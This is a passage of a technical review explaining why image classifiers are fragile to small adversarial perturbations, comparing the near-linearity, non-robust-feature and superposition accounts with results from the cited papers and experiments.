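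If all 3,072 weights on a CIFAR-10 image have the same size m, a perturbation of 8/255 moves the feature by about 96m when its signs are chosen to match those of the weights, and typically by about 1.7m when its signs are random. This is the 55-fold gap from the first section, and it equals √3,072 because the total of random contributions grows only with the square root of their number.

The factor is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. It is largest when all the weights have equal magnitude, so an attacker gains most when a feature depends slightly on every pixel. The factor is about 44 for normally distributed weights and 1 for a feature that depends on a single pixel value.

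Under an L-infinity budget, the change in a feature from a chosen perturbation grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. On a 224 × 224 color photograph, moving every value one step out of 255 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts a linear feature by 590m if every weight has magnitude m. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", in which a faint pattern that matches the weights can affect the feature more than everything a person sees in the picture.

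Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers keep deep networks close to weighted sums because near-linear functions are easier to train. A ReLU is linear on either side of zero, and in networks with S-shaped nonlinearities, engineers tune the units to stay mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve.

The best evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is that the fast gradient sign method, a single step that would be exact for a linear function, works on deep networks. At ε = 0.1, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of preprocessed CIFAR-10 images. The paper also reports how a digit classifier's class scores changed as ε increased along the attack direction. The scores moved in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. If the adversarial examples lay in small pockets, the wrong answers would have covered only a narrow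 range.

The linear account also offers an explanation for transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, the same perturbation should mislead them in the same way. Goodfellow and colleagues made perturbations for a deep digit-recognition network and tested the perturbed images on two simpler models, a linear model and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a high score only to images close to a stored pattern. Among images that both the deep network and the simpler model got wrong, the linear model gave the same wrong label as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the RBF network did so 54.3% of the time.

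The RBF network mislabelled 55.4% of perturbed digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network. It was a poor classifier in other respects. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried deeper models of this kind, but those nonlinear enough to resist attack had high error even on their training images. They concluded that models that are easy to train are also easy to perturb.

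### Networks with random weights

If near-linearity is enough to cause the sensitivity, an untrained network with random weights should also be fragile. Several theorems confirm this for networks that sort images into two classes by the sign of one output, f(x).

The linear case shows the main idea. If an image vector x has length √d and the d random weights in w are each normally distributed with variance 1/d, the output w · x has variance 1, so its size is typically about 1. The gradient is w, whose length is also close to 1. A step of length about 1 along the gradient, in the direction that shrinks the output, is therefore enough to flip the output's sign. This step is about 1/√d of the image's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 photograph.

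*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ^2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved that many small gradient steps find a perturbation of roughly this relative size in deep random networks. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step is enough for random two-layer networks. The proof shows that the output is of ordinary size, the gradient is not small, and the gradient barely changes over a distance much longer than the step, so the linear calculation still applies. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to more layers.

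These three results are about fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer. Results for convolutional networks came later. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that small damaging perturbations exist for random convolutional ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width. It does not prove that they exist at the shortest possible distance, and it gives no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that they exist at that distance and gives a way to find them, but under narrower conditions.

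| Theorem | Networks covered | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; each layer far narrower than the one before |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Fully connected, two layers, smooth nonlinearity or ReLU | Width less than exponential in d; with ReLU, also somewhat greater than d |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fully connected, ReLU | Fixed depth; no layer extremely narrow compared with the widest |
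| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth nonlinearity | Fixed depth; layers do not widen much; enough channels in every layer |

The condition on channels is hard to meet for photographs because it also applies to the input. The required number of channels grows with the logarithm of the number of pixel positions, but a colour image has three channels at any size. Excluding ReLU may be less serious, since Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would cover it.

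Daniely and Schacham's theorem holds for any distribution of images, so it applies even to tasks that another classifier, such as a person, can do robustly. Other explanations rely on isoperimetry, the geometric fact that in many dimensions almost every point lies near any boundary that divides the space into two large parts. Isoperimetry explains why damaging perturbations are common but not why they are so easy to find, as *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes, while near-linearity explains both.

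The theorems are about networks with random weights, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the near-linear behaviour. They also prove that a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function if its depth grows fast enough with d, so its output hardly responds to perturbations. There is little evidence from trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of 2 to 8 layers to separate odd from even digits, with each image scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, they found a successful perturbation a few units long, not far from the length of about 1 that the random-weight theory suggests.

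### When the original response grows too

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument ignores the original response, w · x. Adding pixels increases w · x as well as the change caused by the perturbation, w · δ. If both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, adding pixels does not make the perturbation more damaging.

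They tested this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 and training a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Causing 99% of the digits to be misclassified required an L2 perturbation of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one. The perturbation per pixel was about 0.16 at both sizes, even though the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

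The random-network theorems show when the objection fails. Suppose the pixel values are +0.5 or −0.5, measured from mid-grey, and all weights are +m or −m. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the terms in the original response also largely cancel, so its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of values. A chosen perturbation of 8/255 then changes the response by 1.8 times its typical size for 784 values, 3.5 times for 3,072 and 24 times for 150,528. If every weight instead has the same sign as its pixel, nothing cancels, and the perturbation changes the response by 6% however many values there are.

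Enlarging a digit adds pixels that mostly repeat their neighbours, so the weights match the image as well as before. Tanay and Griffin are therefore right that high dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile. It does so when the weights also match the image's content poorly.

They also built a linear problem with no such mismatch. Each image was 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was all black in one class and all white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier had weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. An attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the classifier's boundary, which anyone would notice. Changing each pixel by 8/255 covers only about 6% of that distance, even though the images have 10,000 dimensions.

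### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin themselves attribute the sensitivity to the angle of the classifier's boundary. Real images vary a lot in some directions of pixel space and hardly at all in others. Giving weight to a direction in which they barely vary tilts the boundary but hardly changes the classifier's answers on real images. An attacker, however, can change an answer by moving an image in that direction.

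Suppose two classes have their centres at +1 and −1 along a direction b, and no image varies along another direction, z. A boundary perpendicular to b is at distance 1 from each centre. Tilting it towards z by an angle θ leaves every label unchanged but reduces the distance to cos θ, which is 0.17 at 80° and 0.017 at 89°. The result is similar with some variation along z. In an example from Tanay and Griffin, the variance along z is a millionth of that in the other direction, and increasing the tilt from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data.

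Overfitting can produce such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black and half-white images with pure noise and trained two linear classifiers with the same number of inputs. One was regularised by limiting its weights, and it stayed close to the sensible solution. The other had no limit and fitted even the noise images perfectly. Its weight vector ended up about 87° from the line between the class centres, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations could fool it.

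The choice of features can cause the same problem. Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data for the 3s and 7s so that every direction had equal variance, which greatly magnified directions with almost no variance. The resulting classifier misclassified only 1.5% of new digits, but a pixel change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its answer.

They hypothesised that deep networks fail through a curved version of this tilting, caused by overfitting. This explains transfer less easily, since networks trained on separate images would have to overfit in similar directions. Tilting itself fits the linear argument. It describes how a classifier can acquire weights that match the images poorly, and the sum ε Σ |wᵢ| gives the largest change in output that a perturbation can cause with those weights.

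### How linear trained networks are

A ReLU network is exactly linear within each region of image space where the same units are switched on. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more regions than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation.

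That standard is too strict, because crossing into a new region may switch only one unit out of thousands and hardly alter the gradient. Bartlett and colleagues' proof allows such crossings as long as the total change in the gradient is small compared with the gradient itself, and counting regions does not measure that change.

Evidence about the shape of the boundary is a greater problem for this view. Fawzi and colleagues report that the boundaries of trained networks are almost flat in most random directions but sharply curved in a few, and that a highly nonlinear function can have a flat boundary. If a network were nearly linear across the whole image space, one perturbation would work on most images. Bubeck and colleagues say that they could prove this for their random ReLU networks. In trained networks, according to Fawzi and colleagues, a perturbation made for one image carries over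 only mildly to others. Researchers can compute a single faint pattern that changes the labels of nearly 80% of new photographs, but the review links its success to directions in which the boundary curves towards many images at once. Near-linearity thus describes a trained network reasonably well close to one image, but poorly over longer distances.

### Robust training at the same dimension

Adversarial training directly tests how much of the sensitivity dimension explains, because it doesn't change the number of pixels. The ordinary ResNet-18 described at the start and Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network both take 3,072 input values. Under attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 classified no images correctly, while the adversarially trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD.

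This refutes the claim that many dimensions make fragility inevitable, but Goodfellow and colleagues did not make that claim for deep networks. A linear model's output cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between images. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can meet both conditions, but ordinary training does not require it to.

Even for a linear classifier, the damage depends on the weights as well as their number. Let y be +1 or −1 for the correct class and b a constant. The worst-case lead of the correct class is then

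y(w · x + b) − ε Σ |wᵢ|

Two classifiers might both give the correct class a lead of 50 on an image, with absolute weights that sum to 1,000 in one and 2,000 in the other. If each pixel can change by up to 8/255, the worst-case leads are about 19 and −13, so only the first classifier is still right. Adversarial training raises this worst-case lead, whereas ordinary training raises only the lead on the unperturbed image.

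*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) makes a similar reply. It conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions in which images vary little, so a successful perturbation has to look more like a real difference between classes.

Neither reply fully explains what happens in training. Bubeck and colleagues note that theory does not yet explain why training against one-step attacks protects so little against multi-step attacks. The linear argument also takes the weights as given. It shows how much a small perturbation can change the output for those weights, but not why ordinary training on photographs produces weights that allow such large changes.

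## The view that networks rely on patterns that are predictive but fragile

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that help predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Ordinary training aims only at accuracy, so it gives weight to any pattern that predicts the label. A texture too faint for people to notice gets as much weight as a pair of ears if it predicts "cat" equally well. On this view, much of the sensitivity to small perturbations comes from the images and the training goal, so a better-designed network would still have it.

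### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. They scale each feature f to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above 0, if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above 0, if this remains true when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation for each image:

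E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but its worst-case average is below zero, so an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

The striped images from the first section contain such a feature. Average brightness is higher by a in one class and lower by a in the other. Dividing this shift by a gives a feature that equals y on every image, so its usefulness is 1, the highest possible value. An L-infinity perturbation of size 2a can move the feature by 2, which makes its worst-case usefulness −1.

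The worst-case usefulness of any weighted sum of the pixels is its ordinary usefulness minus ε Σ |wᵢ|, if clipping to the valid brightness range is ignored. The subtracted term also appears in the linear argument, which Goodfellow and colleagues use to explain how much damage a given set of weights allows. Ilyas and colleagues explain why training would produce those weights.

Suppose, as a simple example, that two classes form bell-shaped clouds of points centred at μ and −μ, with independent directions of variance σᵢ². The most accurate classifier gives direction i a weight proportional to μᵢ/σᵢ². A direction with μᵢ = 1 and σᵢ = 1 separates the classes as well as one with μᵢ = 0.1 and σᵢ = 0.1, but the second gets ten times the weight. A perturbation of only 0.2 along that second direction moves an image from one centre to the other in that direction.

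Ilyas and colleagues analyse adversarial training in this setting, using a slightly relaxed version of the problem. For small L2 budgets, the classifier behaves as if each variance were

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4)

where λ falls as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the weights in the example change from 1 and 10 to about 0.84 and 0.73. The classifier still uses the fragile direction, but far less.

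Tanay and Griffin also blamed directions in which images vary little, but they thought that classifiers relied on these directions because of overfitting. In the example above, by contrast, the fragile direction helps classify new images. Ilyas and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether real photographs contain such predictive but fragile patterns.

### Images rebuilt from a robust network's features

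In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training images. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each training image x, they took another training image at random and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps until its feature vector in the robust network was close to that of x. They gave the result x's label. Because the starting image was chosen at random, any patterns left over from it that the robust network does not use should not predict this label.

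They then trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way and tested it on real photographs. As a control, they repeated the procedure with features from an ordinary network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
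| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from robust features | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from ordinary features | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network somewhat robust, so ordinary training does not always produce a fragile network. The effect also appeared when the new network had a different architecture from the one that supplied the features, which rules out simple copying of weights.

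The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Part of the gap arises because rebuilt images differ from real ones. In one version of the experiment, the network scored 48.3% on real test images at a budget of 0.25 and 62.5% on rebuilt test images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 budget of 0.5, not far below the original figure, but only 12.4% at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They conclude that robust features alone are not enough to make a network robust.

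### Perturbed images with the attack's target as their label

The second experiment tested whether a network can learn from non-robust features alone. Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class for each training image, used PGD to perturb the image until an ordinary network gave it that class, and then relabeled the image as the target class. They limited each perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, which averages about 2.3 brightness steps per pixel value, so the images looked unchanged but mislabeled.

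In one version the target class was random, and in the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer". They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unperturbed photographs with the correct labels. They also used Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet animals into nine classes, with an L2 perturbation budget of 3.

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
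|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target as label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The next-class version is the stricter test because a network that learned from what people see would label a real cat "deer" and get almost everything wrong. The new network instead gave the correct label for 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. When an adversarially trained network supplied the perturbations, the result reversed, with 5.8% correct and 65.5% shifted.

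The best evidence that the perturbations carry real information about the classes is that a second network can learn from them how to classify untouched photographs. It could not do this if the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network.

### Shared patterns and transfer

If this view is correct, perturbations should transfer between networks. Networks that learn from similar photographs are likely to pick up similar fragile patterns, and an attack that reverses a pattern for one network will then mislead the others. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed transfer to a resemblance between networks, and shared patterns in the data would explain that resemblance.

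Ilyas and colleagues tested the prediction by training five architectures on the next-class images, which were made with perturbations from a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often after ordinary training. The sample is small, but the result links two measurements that otherwise have no obvious connection.

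Patterns that fool several networks can be meaningful to people. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) measured how similar pairs of classifiers are in their sensitivity to perturbations. The similarity was near zero if either classifier was ordinary, but consistently positive between adversarially trained classifiers, even with different architectures. Plain PGD also transferred better between robust classifiers, where it worked about as well as an attack designed for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations made on robust networks work against a wide range of models, and attributed this to the robust networks' reliance on the visible parts of objects, which many models use.

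Results conflict for non-robust target networks, since *RobustBlack* (2024) found that using a robust source network makes attacks on them less effective. Across these results, perturbations tend to transfer between networks that use similar features, whether or not people can see those features.

### Looking at the features of a robust network

Robust and ordinary networks also differ in what their features reveal about an image. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) inverted the features of both kinds of ResNet-50. Like Sabour and colleagues in 2015, they searched for a change δ that would give a source image the feature vector of an unrelated target image, but at first they did not limit the size of δ.

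With an ordinary network, the resulting image often still looked like the source, although its features nearly matched the target's. With a robust network, the resulting image looked like the target, even for images from classes that were not in the training data.

Engstrom and colleagues then limited the L2 norm of δ. A small change brought the ordinary network's features close to the target's, but the robust network's features came close only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in its training. Adversarial training had therefore changed how the features responded to perturbations much larger than those it used.

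They also searched for images that maximise a single feature. For an ordinary network, this usually produced patterns that mean nothing to people, but for a robust network it produced recognisable shapes. Each feature in the robust network gave the same kind of shape from different starting images, and that shape also appeared in the test photographs that activated the feature most.

Researchers who try to explain networks often use pictures of this kind, and to get readable ones from an ordinary network, they usually add a penalty that favours natural-looking images. Ilyas and colleagues warn that such penalties can hide patterns the network relies on. If a network uses non-robust features, an explanation cannot be both faithful to it and fully meaningful to people, even without superposition (the overlap of many features in one layer). Changing the training can make the features more readable,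 but the explanation is then of a different network.

Fragility may also vary between layers. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, measured it for a layer f with the ratio

R(f) = E[ max over allowed x′ of ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ] / E[ ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ ]

A ratio of 0.1 means that the worst perturbation moves the layer's output a tenth as far as replacing the image with an unrelated one does. The first few layers of AlexNet and VGG, an older network, were almost as stable as those of a robust ResNet, but their later layers were not. Neither network as a whole is much more robust than an ordinary ResNet.

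### Perturbations without a usable pattern

The journal *Distill* published several responses to Ilyas and colleagues. One objection was that a perturbation can slightly strengthen a robust feature. When targets are random, an image's visible content is initially unrelated to its new label, so even a slight change can make that content predictive. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) reports a test in which a linear classifier was trained on the random-target images using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On the next-class images, the same method reached only 6.8%. Robust features therefore account for some of the random-target result, but Goh found no sign that they explain the next-class result.

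The definition of a non-robust feature can also be met when the data contain no fragile pattern that predicts anything. For example, adding a useful robust feature to a useless fragile one gives a sum that predicts the label and that an attacker can reverse. Engstrom and colleagues credit Goh with this construction and accept that it meets the definition. They point out that it cannot explain the next-class experiment, because an attack would flip only the useless part and the new network would learn the wrong labels from the robust part.

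Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a network without carrying any pattern from which another network can learn. The method uses the target network f and ten other networks fᵢ of the same design, each trained from a different random start. It searches for an image that minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

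The first term pushes f towards the target class, and the second keeps the other ten networks correct. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained network and used them to repeat the next-class experiment.

| Perturbation | Fools the original network | Transfers to a new network | Correct labels after next-class training | Shifted labels after next-class training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
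| PGD, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but they hardly transferred, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. A new network trained on ordinary PGD perturbations at 8/255 learned the visible content better than the hidden pattern, giving 40.4% of images the shifted label and 23.7% the correct one. This result also qualifies the original finding of Ilyas and colleagues, who saw the opposite with an L2 budget of 0.5.

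Nakkiran also showed that fragility can arise when the data contain no fragile pattern. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% were mislabelled. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand any perturbation up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer on almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. This supports Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting can cause fragility.

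Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to attribute all adversarial perturbations to useful patterns. They claimed only that such patterns exist, so eliminating overfitting and other faults would not remove the problem. They also noted that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between networks, and that a network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary photographs, as their account of transfer predicts. Another respondent, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was simply copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues answered that it copies the first network's features, and that this could not help it classify new photographs unless those features were predictive.

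*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes from the exchange that the sceptics failed to refute the experiments and largely extended them. That is a fair conclusion about whether predictive but fragile patterns exist, but it does not settle how much of a network's sensitivity they cause, because Nakkiran could fool a network almost every time without using them.

### Training without labels

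Li and colleagues doubt that these patterns are broadly useful. They trained networks on images rebuilt from robust or ordinary features, using supervised classification and three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning brings together the features of altered copies of one image, masked modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion removes added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features learned by each method and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original images.

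On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Perturbations transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when both methods used a ResNet-50. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

These results limit the account's explanation of transfer, which depends on networks learning the same patterns, but they are weaker evidence against the patterns' existence. A method that doesn't use labels is unlikely to preserve a faint pattern that is useful mainly for predicting them. The pattern can still be useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, which requires only a correlation with the label.

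### Whether robust features are closer to human ones

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, so its features might become more like those that people use. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used robust networks to find perturbations that strongly changed which category people reported seeing, sometimes to a category chosen in advance. These perturbations had an L2 norm of at most 30, and random perturbations of that size leave human judgements intact.

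*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier test that used small images that a robust and an ordinary network classified differently. People's judgments tended to match the robust network's. The paper's own experiment compared robust networks with each other.

The study used four ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. Two were convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L), which process an image as a set of patches. For each pair of networks, a search program adjusted the inputs of an image generator, which kept the pictures object-like, until the two networks gave different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty participants then chose between the two networks' answers for the final set of 1,008 images, with ten people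 judging each image.

| Network | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Agreement with people on images made to target it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% |

Participants chose the same answer as the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, so the images were not simply ambiguous. Yet they agreed with the networks about 50% of the time, even when they were certain of their answers.

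The design explains part of this result. The two networks being compared always disagree, so each human answer matches exactly one of them, and the average over the four networks has to be 50%. But the design doesn't explain why no network stood out. In simulations where one network matched human judgement, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

Reznik and colleagues avoided this restriction by running all the images through 17 other robust networks that the images did not target. On average, the networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy were not measurably closer to people.

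All 21 networks were robust, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary networks would do worse. The images also differed from real photographs by far more than the small changes used in adversarial training. Together with the earlier test, the results suggest that robust networks are more like people than ordinary networks are in some respects, but that their boundaries between categories still differ from people's.

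Another method leads to a similar conclusion. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until a network's features at a chosen layer matched those for a photograph. For ten standard vision networks, people could hardly recognise the images made from the last layers, although the networks classified them like the originals. Changes to training or architecture made the images easier to recognise, but in every model they remained much harder than real photographs.

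Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much images can vary while a network still confidently assigns them to one class. They adjusted random noise until the network gave the class a probability above 0.9, then estimated how many dimensions the resulting images varied in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions. By the same measure, real photographs of a class varied in about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to produce images that varied in fewer dimensions, but even for the most robust networks the number was far higher than for photographs. Recognisable images began to appear only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

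Salvatore and colleagues propose that networks are sensitive to small perturbations because the set of images they assign to each class has a high dimension. A class that fills nearly the whole image space lies close to every image. But a fragile network assigns noise to a class after only a slight change to the noise, so the resulting samples remain almost as varied as the noise. The high dimension may therefore be partly another measure of the sensitivity.

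### Small perturbations and human choices

If adversarial perturbations carry real patterns, people might respond to them slightly. Early studies, which used more conspicuous images, reached conflicting conclusions. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could anticipate the labels that machines gave to such images. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines fell to near chance with controls for the choice of images and answer options.

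Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used fainter perturbations, of 2 to 16 brightness steps. In their most informative experiment, 389 people saw two copies of the same photograph, for example one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". With no time limit, they chose the copy that looked more like a cat or, in other trials, more like a truck. Always picking the more distorted copy would not have helped overall, because the right choice depended on the question.

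At 2 brightness steps, people chose the copy favoured by the perturbation 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose the favoured copy 85.3% of the time. When people were asked to name the object in a single image, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

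People can therefore detect something in the perturbations, but it influences them far less than it influences networks. Veerabadran and colleagues made the perturbations with several networks at once, which favours patterns that many networks share. Perturbations like Nakkiran's, which fool one network but not others, might not influence people at all.

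## The view that features packed into too few dimensions interfere

A third explanation for the sensitivity is that the features in a layer interfere with one another. A network may represent more features of an image than a layer has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Changing one feature then also changes the values that later layers receive for others. Each of these side effects is small, but an attacker can make many of them add up.

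### Storing and reading out features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a very small network. Its input x is a list of m feature values, such as how strongly an image shows fur or a wheel, rather than a list of pixels. The network squeezes these values into n numbers, with n smaller than m, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₘwₘ

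x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature has a direction wᵢ in the n-dimensional layer, and h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read out feature i, the network takes the dot product of h with wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and applies the ReLU. Before the last two steps, the readout is

wᵢ · h = ‖wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} (wᵢ · wⱼ) xⱼ

The sum on the right is the interference from other features. It would be zero if all the directions were at right angles to each other, but a space of n dimensions can contain only n such directions.

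Trained networks pack in more features, despite the interference, when the features are rarer. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so interference is usually small, and the ReLU and a slightly negative bᵢ remove much of it. Packing never helped a network without the ReLU.

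### Three features in a plane

Suppose that three features have directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two is −0.5, so with no bias the readout of feature 1 before the ReLU is

x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values. If features 1 and 2 are both present, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are read at half their true values.

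An attacker who can change x by an L2 distance of r moves the first readout most by changing x in the direction of the readout's coefficients, (1, −0.5, −0.5). This vector has length √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so the readout moves by 1.22r. If each of the three features had its own dimension, the readout would move by at most r. The best perturbation is about r × (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), and a third of its effect comes from features 2 and 3.

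The same calculation works for m directions of length 1 spread evenly over n dimensions. "Evenly" means the squared dot products of any unit vector with the m directions add up to m/n. Since wᵢ is a unit vector, the coefficients of its readout have length √(m/n). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, the factor is √5 ≈ 2.24.

Under an L-infinity budget, the absolute coefficients add up instead. For the three features in a plane, they sum to 2. For 100 features in 20 dimensions, they can sum to as much as 21 if all the overlaps have the same size. This applies the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to features rather than pixels.

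An L2 factor of 2.24 is modest, but Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the damage compounds because an attacker can use interference in every layer. Ten layers with a factor of 2.24 each would multiply a perturbation by 3,125. Like the product of Lipschitz constants, this figure may be far too pessimistic. The toy attacker also changes the features directly, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can change only pixels and has to find small pixel changes that move the interfering features.

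### Packing and vulnerability in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with perturbations whose L2 norm was a tenth of the average input's. Gradient attacks worked badly when features were very rare, because most ReLUs then output zero and gave no gradient. They therefore used the weight matrix W to calculate the best attack on each feature, and chose the most harmful one. As superposition set in, vulnerability more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

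More data would not fix the interference between packed features, because packing gives the lowest error for sufficiently rare features even with unlimited data. This differs from overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin blamed for fragile classifiers and which more data should fix. Adversarial training reduced the packing, but eliminated it only when the perturbations were 80% of the input's length. Elhage and colleagues declined to guess how much of the sensitivity of real networks comes from superposition.

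Gorton and Lewis repeated the work with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks, with each feature present in between 10% and 100% of the inputs. Vulnerability again rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They then trained networks adversarially, on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. For features of the same rarity, these networks stored fewer features per dimension than the ordinarily trained ones. In the networks they compared in detail, average interference was about twice as high after ordinary training as after adversarial training.

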